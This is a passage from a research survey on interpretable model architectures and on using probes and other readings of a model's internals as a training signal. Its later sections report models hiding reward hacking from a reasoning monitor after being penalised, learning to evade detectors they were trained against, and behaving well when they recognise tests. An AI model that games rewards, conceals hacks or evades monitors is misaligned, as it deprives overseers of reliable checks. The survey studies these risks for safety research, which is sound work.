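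Members of the team measured readability by spending one or two minutes on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and judging whether a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed with the usual design and about 60% with the softmax design. In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. The largest model's neurons may also represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the usual activation function scored about halfway between the two designs, so the softmax accounts for only part of the gain.

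The normalisation also allowed superposition to return. Suppose one pattern gives four neurons inputs of (4, 4, 0, 0) and a weaker one gives them (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU turns these into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the second pattern looks minor. Normalisation then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A model can therefore spread features over many neurons at low activations and still use them at full strength, while an analyst looking only at the examples that activate each neuron most strongly won't see them.

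Elhage and colleagues found signs of this when they sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large. They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. However, they had first tried normalisation to make training easier, and that alone may explain the recovery. They later became more pessimistic about the two-minute test, because clean strong activations are little evidence that the weak ones are clean too, especially in a design that encourages the strong ones to be clean.

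### Keeping only the top K activations

The Sparse Transformer sets weak activations to exactly zero, and no later rescaling can bring them back. In the design that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, describe, each MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\mathrm{in}}x)\big)$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations, so a layer can use at most $K$ neurons on one token. The width setting $M$ is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the dimension of the residual stream, 256. The main model has $M=32$ and $K=8$, so each layer uses at most 8 of its 8,192 neurons per token. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-4 also used TopK, but here the sparse units are the model's own neurons, so there is no reconstruction error.

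Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, with different widths and limits. To score readability, they had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to tell ten passages that activate the neuron from ten that don't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | $M$ | $K$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 1 | no limit | 0.565 |
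| Dense model with about the same loss | 4 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense model of the same width | 32 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 32 | 8 | 0.866 |

Widening the network alone improves the score a little, and limiting the number of active neurons improves it much more. A sparse network with random weights would be another useful control, since SAE features from random networks can also score well.

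The researchers then looked for circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. They added neurons to a circuit until it kept at least 95% of that probability with all other MLP neurons set to zero. This took 11 neurons. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others represent hunger and a named character, and later ones promote verbs and then "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

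Circuits of at most 50 neurons met the same standard for 15 of 16 prompts, with a median of 12 neurons. Some of these circuits are incomplete. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to produce "mirror", but removing them leaves 90% of its probability, so other neurons can also produce it. Each circuit covers only one prompt, and the attention heads are kept but not explained. It is also unclear how much the limit shrinks circuits, because there is no matching count for a dense model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also reports that ordinary neurons are already as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

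### Buying back performance with width

Limiting the active neurons raises the loss, and widening the layers lowers it again. Korznikov and colleagues fitted this relation to their models:

$$L(M,K) = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

Take a model with $M=8$ and $K=64$, which has 2,048 neurons per layer. The formula gives a loss of 1.472. Cutting $K$ to 8 raises the loss to 1.519. To bring it back to 1.472, the width has to grow by a factor of

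$$8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

or to about 4,650 neurons per layer.

That seems a small increase in loss for using an eighth as many neurons per token, but the example starts from a model that is already sparse. A dense model reaches about the same loss as the main Sparse Transformer with $M=4$ instead of 32, so going from dense to sparse at the same loss took eight times the width. The formula is also imprecise for differences this small. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466, and this error is about half the increase in the example. Very wide layers also waste neurons. At $M=64$ and $K=8$, 22.9% of neurons almost never activated, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

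The Sparse Transformer is probably more useful for now as a test for other tools, because researchers know which units it uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its layers and gave each the correct number of units and the correct $K$. The transcoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the real neurons' output vectors, compared with 0.46 for the SAE's. They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one of them mixed body parts with time expressions. This shows that compression can produce superposition, but not whether ordinary training does, because the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one.

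### Experts with one role

Extra width takes compute, because the program has to calculate all 8,192 activations before it can choose eight. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this work by having a router choose a few MLP blocks, or experts, before calculating their activations. If expert $j$ has activations $z^{(j)}$, output weights $W^{(j)}$ and router weight $\omega_j$, the layer's output is

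$$\hat y = \sum_j W^{(j)}\big(\omega_j z^{(j)}\big)$$

A mixture-of-experts layer is the same as one very wide MLP in which most activations are zero. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and two in use, the layer has 16,384 neurons, and at most 4,096 are active.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, give two reasons why a mixture-of-experts model may still be hard to read. Nearly all the neurons inside a chosen expert are active, so each neuron can still mix several meanings. Training also adjusts the router only to improve predictions, so the router could send unrelated text, such as French recipes and chess notation, to the same expert if predictions didn't suffer.

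Ordinary experts do seem to specialise somewhat, though nothing in their training guarantees it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how well small sets of neurons detect a concept, and found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models. The gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. Most experts had narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. However, part of this apparent specialisation may come from the router sending each expert a narrow range of text, as inneratom-ai's clustering check suggested.

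Yang and colleagues' design, MoE-X, adds pressure towards sparsity in both places. Its experts use ReLU, which leaves most of their activations at exactly zero, and its router selects the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router treats an expert's input weights as draws from normal distributions. It can then quickly calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the inputs to the expert's $D$ neurons, and estimate the number of active ones as

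$$D\,\Phi(\mu/s)$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $a$. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, $\mu/s=-1$ gives about 325 active neurons and $\mu/s=-2$ gives about 47, so the router would select the second. Training can raise an expert's chance of selection by making its activations sparser.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on written records of chess games, where neurons can represent known facts about the board. In the table, coverage measures how well the best neuron for each fact detects it, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models use about the same number of parameters per token.

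| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture-of-experts model already has nearly all of MoE-X's advantage in coverage. Switching its experts to ReLU raised reconstruction to 0.829, and adding MoE-X's router raised it by a further 0.011.

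Monet, a 2024 design with many small experts that are each meant to have a single meaning, predicted chess moves well but scored below the dense model on both measures of readability. It selects experts by combining entries from shorter lists, so two lists of 100 entries can identify 10,000 experts. Experts with an entry in common share part of their selection score, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this prevents them from specialising independently. They developed a competing design and tested Monet on small chess models, so their results are weak evidence about how it performs on language.

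MoE-X also works on ordinary text. The larger of two versions, which uses 555 million parameters per token, had a perplexity of 14.8 on web text, compared with 15.4 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better. The smaller version did slightly worse than the ordinary model of its size, at 19.4 compared with 18.4. In an automated labelling test, the smaller version's neurons did about as well as SAE features from GPT-2 small, and the larger version's neurons did better than those features.

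### Predictions through labelled concepts

With all these designs, researchers still have to find out what each unit means. A concept bottleneck sets the meanings in advance. The first part of the model turns the input $x$ into scores for labelled concepts, $c = g(x)$, and the second part predicts from those scores alone, $y = f(c)$. If the only concepts for a film review are "praises the acting" and "complains about the length", the prediction can depend only on those two scores. That works for a simple classifier, but language models need a hybrid design that adds an unlabelled channel $z$, so that $y = f(c,z)$.

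According to a survey by Gao and colleagues, CB-LLM, a hybrid design from 2025, uses adversarial training to keep the labelled concepts out of the extra channel, $z$. One network learns to predict the concepts from $z$, while the model learns to prevent this. A stronger network might still recover the concepts from $z$.

Guide Labs built a hybrid bottleneck into Steerling-8B, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of writing one token at a time. The company's announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives the training data as 1.35 trillion tokens. Between the last transformer layer and the output layer, a concept module splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

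$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers about 33,000 labelled concepts, each with an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a vector $K_i$. The second covers about 100,000 unlabelled concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out. Because the output layer is linear, each concept adds an exact amount to the score of each word. If "Investing" has an activation of 0.5 and its vector has a dot product of 2 with the output weights for "stocks", it adds 1 to that word's score.

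In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in data and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. The company isolated that effect in tests on smaller models and found a small, constant reduction in performance. But the largest of these models used about $3\times10^{20}$ operations, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as many ($7.6\times10^{22}$).

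### Ways round the labels

Useful information bypasses the module's concepts through the residual, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the constraint when it describes the module as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. The residual is defined as whatever makes the three parts add up to $h$, so the output layer of the finished model receives exactly what it would receive without the module. The concepts constrain the model only during training, which sometimes drops the residual to discourage reliance on it. Guide Labs' researchers tried leaving the residual out altogether, but the model lost enough capability that they kept it.

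They measure how much of a word's score comes from concepts as

$$\frac{|\text{labelled}|+|\text{unlabelled}|}{|\text{labelled}|+|\text{unlabelled}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

where each term is that part's contribution to the score. Steerling-8B averages 88%. But this figure counts concepts that have no labels, so the share a person can read is lower. It also ignores cancellation. If the labelled concepts add 10, the unlabelled ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 2, the measure is 91%, although the final score equals the residual's contribution.

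Information about a labelled concept may also end up among the unlabelled ones. Training penalises linear correlation between the two groups, which is enough to stop them from duplicating each other in the linear output layer. They can still have a nonlinear relationship. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 determines its own square but has no linear correlation with it. The linear correlation between the groups also rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, which Guide Labs attributes to heavy masking of the input and to the model relying more on its own concept predictions. The correlation was lower again after a further phase of training.

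The labelled activations can also suffer from concept leakage, where an activation carries information beyond its label. For example, activations of 0.71 and 0.74 might both indicate "sports" but stand for different genders. To discourage this, training replaces the model's concept predictions with the true labels, always at first and about half the time later on. A direct test for leakage would be to train a probe to predict gender from the "sports" activation alone.

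Each labelled concept in *Steerling-8B* affects the output by adding a known amount to the word scores. But a forum post objects that the concepts may have no causal effect on the model's decisions. The concept module comes after all the transformer layers, which may have already determined what the model will write. "Investing" could be active because the model is about to mention stocks, and the concepts' contributions to the scores wouldn't show why. Guide Labs accepts that its guarantees cover only specific questions about an output and don't make every neuron and attention head understandable.

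Steering tests whether the model responds to its own concepts. Near the end of pretraining, adding a concept's vector to the activations brought out the concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt, scoring 1.07 out of 2 against 0.91. However, steering produced lower-quality text, scoring 0.97 out of 2 against 1.59 for prompting. About a third of the concepts, the less frequent ones, never activated at any steering strength. The team therefore included steering in the next phase of training.

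### Size, performance and circuits

| Design | Largest model | Performance lost | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | 50 billion parameters | almost none with the extra normalisation | direct effects on the output in a one-layer model |
| Sparse Transformer | about 43 million weights, without embeddings | main model needs eight times the width of a dense one | small circuits for single prompts, without attention |
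| MoE-X | 555 million parameters per token | perplexity 4% lower to 6% higher than an ordinary mixture of experts | not tested |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | small in tests on smaller models | only the last step, from concepts to words |

In the one-layer SoLU model, each neuron affects the output directly, so Elhage and colleagues could read its effect from the weights. One neuron activates on base64, a way of encoding data as text, and raises the probability that more mixed-case strings will follow. This method doesn't work in deeper models, because later layers process a neuron's output. The Sparse Transformer comes closest to readable circuits over several layers, but its neurons mostly represent simple features of children's stories. Steerling-8B is far more capable, but its labels apply only after the layers that do most of the computation.

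SoLU is also the only one of these designs that researchers have tested at 50 billion parameters, where most of its benefit disappeared. The largest MoE-X model uses about a ninetieth as many parameters per token, and the largest Sparse Transformer is about a thousand times smaller, so either design could also lose most of its benefit at that size.

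## Using readings of a model's internals as a training signal

The penalties and designs described so far aim to make a model easier to read. Developers can also use readings of a model's internals to change how it behaves. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to teach a 12-billion-parameter model to correct its own false claims, and the probes still worked after training. Many safety researchers oppose this kind of training because developers may need the same tools to check whether a finished model is safe.

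Neel Nanda defends research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* and describes three forms this training can take. Developers can add a probe's score to the loss and let gradients pass through the probe. They can add the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, where no gradients pass through the probe. Or they can alter the activations themselves while the model trains. In each case, they can also retrain the probe or other tool as the model changes.

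### What a falling probe score can mean

Suppose a developer wants a model to deceive less. Let $r(x)$ be the task reward for a response $x$, and $h(x)$ the model's activations as it writes the response. A reward that subtracts a probe's score $p$ is

$$R(x) = r(x) - \beta\, p(h(x))$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In the example below, a deceptive response earns a task reward of 1 and an honest one earns 0.7, because deception can make a poor answer look good. The probe scores 1 when it detects deception and 0 otherwise, it never raises a false alarm, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

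| | Deceptive responses | Share of these detected | Average probe score | Average task reward | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.640 |
| Model deceives less | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.685 |
| Probe detects less | 40% | 22.5% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.775 |

The probe score falls to 0.09 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the score which change took place. The total reward is higher if the model keeps deceiving and the probe no longer detects it. Raising $\beta$ wouldn't change which case earns the higher reward, because the penalty is the same in both.

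Which change training produces depends partly on which is easier to reach. If the score is part of the loss, its gradient shows how to adjust every weight to lower the score, whether or not the behaviour changes. Reinforcement learning treats the score as a fixed number attached to a finished response. In its simplest form, the update follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x)-\bar R)\,\nabla \log \pi(x)\big]$$

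where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model writes $x$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely. The gradient of $p$ doesn't appear, so training can lower the score only by favouring responses that already happen to score low.

Nanda is less worried about this second method, but he doesn't know how much harder a probe is to break this way. A commenter on his post guesses that the method is worse, because gradients through a probe mostly break that one probe, while reinforcement learning may teach the model to avoid triggering probes in general. In experiments, models have learned to evade a detector when developers trained against it.

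### Changing the activations during finetuning

The next two methods change a model's activations while it trains on new data, so that it learns one thing from the data and not another. Neither uses a probe's score.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes an unwanted concept. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, training replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

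For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, then $h'=(0,4)$. Later layers receive nothing along $v$, so the model has to learn the task without it. Gradients pass through the altered activations to the weights, but the projection removes their component along $v$. The developers stop the ablation when training ends.

One use is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more widely. For example, a model trained on insecure code could fit the data by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming malicious in general. Ablating directions related to malice during training makes general malice harder to learn.

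Nanda, who worked on the method, says this may be enough because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. Suppose that learning the broad lesson takes 1 unit of change to the weights, and learning the narrow one takes 3. The ablation then has to make the broad lesson only slightly more than 2 units harder for gradient descent to learn the narrow one instead. If only the broad lesson fitted the data, the ablation would have to block every workaround that training could find.

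Nanda says the method seems to work "somewhat", but this describes how the model generalises, not whether $v$ still tracks the concept after training. The finetuned model may also represent the concept along other directions. Researchers could test this by looking for the concept again from scratch.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives an example with no easy alternative. A model trains on text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate, and the developer wants it to learn only the maths. To see what an update would teach, Goodfire compares the gradient with the features of an SAE. With $f_i(h_t)$ for the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ and $w_i$ for its direction, the score is

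$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(h_t)\;\Big(w_i\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}\Big)$$

The high-scoring features include ones for maths, pirate speech and incidental traits such as encouraging language. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to learn the style. A model can't predict pirate text well without representing how pirates talk, so training on that text keeps pushing the model to learn it. Goodfire says other algorithms can select what the model learns, but the essay doesn't describe them. It discusses a hypothetical language model that follows a written constitution and decides which lessons to keep from each training example.

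Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait during finetuning instead of removing it. Researchers add a multiple of the trait's persona vector to the model's activations. A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers can compute it by subtracting the average activation on responses without the trait from the average on responses with it.

Suppose, for example, that the finetuning data contain a lot of flattery, and a model predicts them best when its activation along the sycophancy direction is 3 units higher than usual. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they add those 3 units. If steering adds them during finetuning, the weights don't need to change in that respect, and when the developers remove the steering, the model is no more sycophantic than before. If steering adds only 2 units, finetuning changes the weights to add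 the other 1. If steering adds 5, finetuning may change the weights to subtract 2, which could make the finished model unusually blunt.

This account simplifies by assuming that the trait works like a single adjustable quantity. The added vector is a constant, so gradients pass through to the weights unchanged. The method doesn't reward the model for a lower reading on the vector, so training doesn't directly push it to hide the trait from the vector. But success still means only that the model behaves well, so researchers would have to recompute the vector on the finetuned model to find out whether the old one still measures the trait. Goodfire names preventative steering and concept ablation among the methods that inspired its own work.

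### Rewarding a model for fixing false claims

Hallucinations, the false claims that language models make, are expensive to train against directly. A long answer contains dozens of claims, and checking each one takes a capable model with access to web search. Prasad and colleagues replaced most of this checking with probes on Google's Gemma 3 12B:

1. Gemma writes long answers to questions on subjects such as law, biology and history, from a dataset of about 20,000.
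2. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. When that probability is high enough, Gemma receives the claim in a separate context. It decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

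Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training examples, using web search to check the claims. The probes are deliberately simple because a large reward model can fit the same labels in many ways, some of which fail on new cases. A small probe has fewer ways to fit them and relies on what Gemma already represents.

The reward multiplies the probe's score by two scores that the original Gemma model assigns from the response's text, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. A clear, relevant correction with a low probe score therefore still gets a low reward (for example, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08). Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the researchers also set a target of 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. They enforced it with a multiplier that changed during training, as in the constrained methods used for sparsity.

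No gradients pass through the reward probes, which read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the response. The model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations, because the frozen copy receives only the text. It could still learn to word a bad correction so that the probes score it as a good one, which is a risk with any reward model.

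The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, choosing the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its answers.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections and retractions into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer.
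- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

Without the insertions, the reduction was 31%. The untrained Gemma achieved a similar reduction when the researchers gave it the same monitoring probes and inserted its own responses. Much of the 58% therefore comes from monitoring answers as Gemma generates them. The 10 points are the clearest evidence of how training changed the model's ordinary answers.

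The trained model still made many false claims, and the monitoring probes caught 56% of them. The model corrected 22% of those it was alerted to and retracted 36%, so it corrected or retracted about a third of all its false claims.

Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, or 90 times as much. The probes also identified good responses more reliably than Gemma's own written ratings did. When the researchers used each method to choose among 256 responses from the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The activations therefore contain information about the quality of a response that is missing from Gemma's written ratings.

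Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked after training by running them on the trained model instead of the frozen copy and using them to choose among 32 responses. The success rates were essentially the same. This was a single training run of 360 steps. The reward probes read only the frozen copy during training, so the result doesn't show that they would have kept working if the reward had depended on the trained model's own activations.

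The researchers found few side effects. The trained model made as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The trained model scored within about a point of the original on ten standard benchmarks, except for a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. In rare cases, repeated corrections in the middle of an answer caused the text to degenerate. Gemini both labelled the training data and measured the results, so the trained model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers also audited the labels by hand.

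### A penalty on written reasoning

A training run that Google described in October 2026 shows how a penalty can hide a problem without reducing it. Google applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty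 on its reasoning probably caused the change.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the hacking terms decline and might have concluded that the model was improving.

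These results concern written reasoning, so applying them to activations is an inference. The two cases are similar in that both penalties target a sign of the behaviour that can disappear while the behaviour continues. But a model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning more easily than it can stop representing something it needs to compute. Hiding a representation from a probe might therefore take more training or make the model worse at its task. The method Prasad and colleagues used differs further because its probes read a frozen copy of the model.

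Google tries to avoid this pressure in its production models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying it avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has an incentive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

### A tool for training or a test

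Some safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only as a test. A developer would train the model by other means, then use probes and similar tools to check it for lies or hidden plans.

One commenter on Nanda's post argues that activations deserve special protection. Developers who train against bad behaviour can still look for its causes in the written reasoning, or in the activations if the reasoning has become unreliable too. But if they train against the activations and the bad behaviour seems to stop, they have nothing left to check, and the model may have learned to hide what it is doing.

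Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for what developers want. Most people accept this when the proxy is based on a model's behaviour, but not when it is based on the model's written reasoning or activations. He sees no reason in principle why activations should be off limits, but whether they should be depends on facts that nobody has established. He also thinks that readings of a model's internals could help with goals that are hard to specify through behaviour, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not only because it knows someone is watching.

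He also questions how much there is to protect. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he says the use of interpretability in safety reports on new models is experimental. He says researchers haven't yet shown that readings of a model's internals are useful for anything important, apart from probes that detect misuse. This is a reasonable point about current tools, but people who want to keep the test separate mostly worry about future models, for which the tools might be better and the need greater.

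The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The same commenter expects AI companies to adopt any method that improves their products unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide things. As an example, the commenter says that Anthropic initially trained on written reasoning and that OpenAI had to publish a paper to establish the danger. Companies would be tempted to use a technique that seemed to cure reward hacking, even if no independent detector could confirm the cure. Nanda answers that this is a reason to do the research, since others could easily test whether a new method leads to hidden behaviour. He adds that they would also have to show that the method had failed at its purpose or damaged an important tool.

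Researchers also disagree about how soon this could affect the most capable models. Nanda thinks that changing a leading company's training systems would be so much trouble that nobody will do it without a large benefit. Another commenter estimates that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days. Nanda accepts that this would be easier, and notes that the reward models companies have long used are essentially probes on the last layer. That precedent is only somewhat reassuring, because a lie detector has to find something the model may have a reason to conceal, while a reward model scores how good a response is.

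Some critics fear that Goodfire will sell such methods to leading AI companies. Nanda doubts that this is its main plan. Goodfire argues that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and start again, without seeing what the model learns along the way. It says readings during training would let them correct the model as it learns. Goodfire accepts that using interpretability for both training and testing creates a tension, and says that any solution would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run.

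### How far the safeguards go

Goodfire's main proposal is to train with one set of tools and test with another. The training tools have to be fast, so they might be SAEs or transcoders. For testing, which can use much more compute, developers could reserve activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) or AI agents with plenty of time to investigate. Natural language autoencoders could probably be used for testing too.

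How much protection a second detector adds depends on how different it is from the first. If two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive responses and their misses are independent, only 1% of deceptive responses get past both. If they miss the same responses, the second adds nothing. Two probes trained on the same examples probably have similar weaknesses. Goodfire points out that the field's most successful tools so far, such as SAEs, all make similar assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training could weaken several of them together. It is therefore more hopeful about flexible tools such as activation oracles.

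A separate test can also become part of training by accident. Suppose every training run produces a model that still deceives, and each model has a 10% chance of passing the final test. A developer who rejects the failures and trains up to ten models has a 65% chance of ending up with a deceptive model that passes. Repeated selection favours models that the test can't catch, even though no gradient comes from the test. To limit this, developers would have to use the test rarely and investigate each failure instead of just training again.

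Freezing the probe is another safeguard. Nanda worries more about methods that retrain the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps. Each new probe finds the concept wherever it has moved, so training keeps acting against it, and he expects this to produce models that nobody can easily probe. With a frozen probe, he thinks researchers could probably train a new one on the finished model. One commenter objects that if a new probe can still find a concept after it has moved once, it may be just as easy to find after another move. Nanda answers that repeated retraining pushes much harder toward a model in which the concept can't be probed at all. Neither cites an experiment that settles this. A frozen probe can go out of date, though, because the meaning of a model's components may drift during training.

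Freezing the model that the probe reads, as Prasad and colleagues did, gives stronger protection but limits what the probe can detect. A frozen copy can judge whether a correction looks sound from the text and its existing knowledge. If the trained model lies about a plan it formed during training, the copy may be unable to tell. To learn whether a model acted for the right reason, a developer would need to read that model's own activations, which the frozen copy was meant to avoid.

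Developers can also limit how long they optimise against a reading. In Goodfire's experiment, most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps, although the model was still getting better at corrections at step 360. Goodfire says the approach has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation might still make it easier for the model to fool the probe than to learn the behaviour. Nobody knows how much optimisation that would take, and it may take less in more capable models.

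Behavioural checks are the most direct way to tell whether the behaviour changed. Goodfire could measure hallucinations because Gemini could check claims against the web, and Google could detect silent hacks because they left signs in the solutions. A hidden motive may leave no such evidence, particularly in a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Probe rewards are therefore easier to verify for faults that developers can already detect by other means than for the motives Nanda hopes they could address.

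Researchers could avoid this problem by planting the motive themselves, as Anthropic did in its auditing game. They could train such a model against one probe, then measure whether it still pursues the planted objective and whether the other tools can still detect that objective. Varying the method would help answer several questions Nanda lists as open, including whether a new probe works on the model after training and how much withholding the probe's gradients matters.
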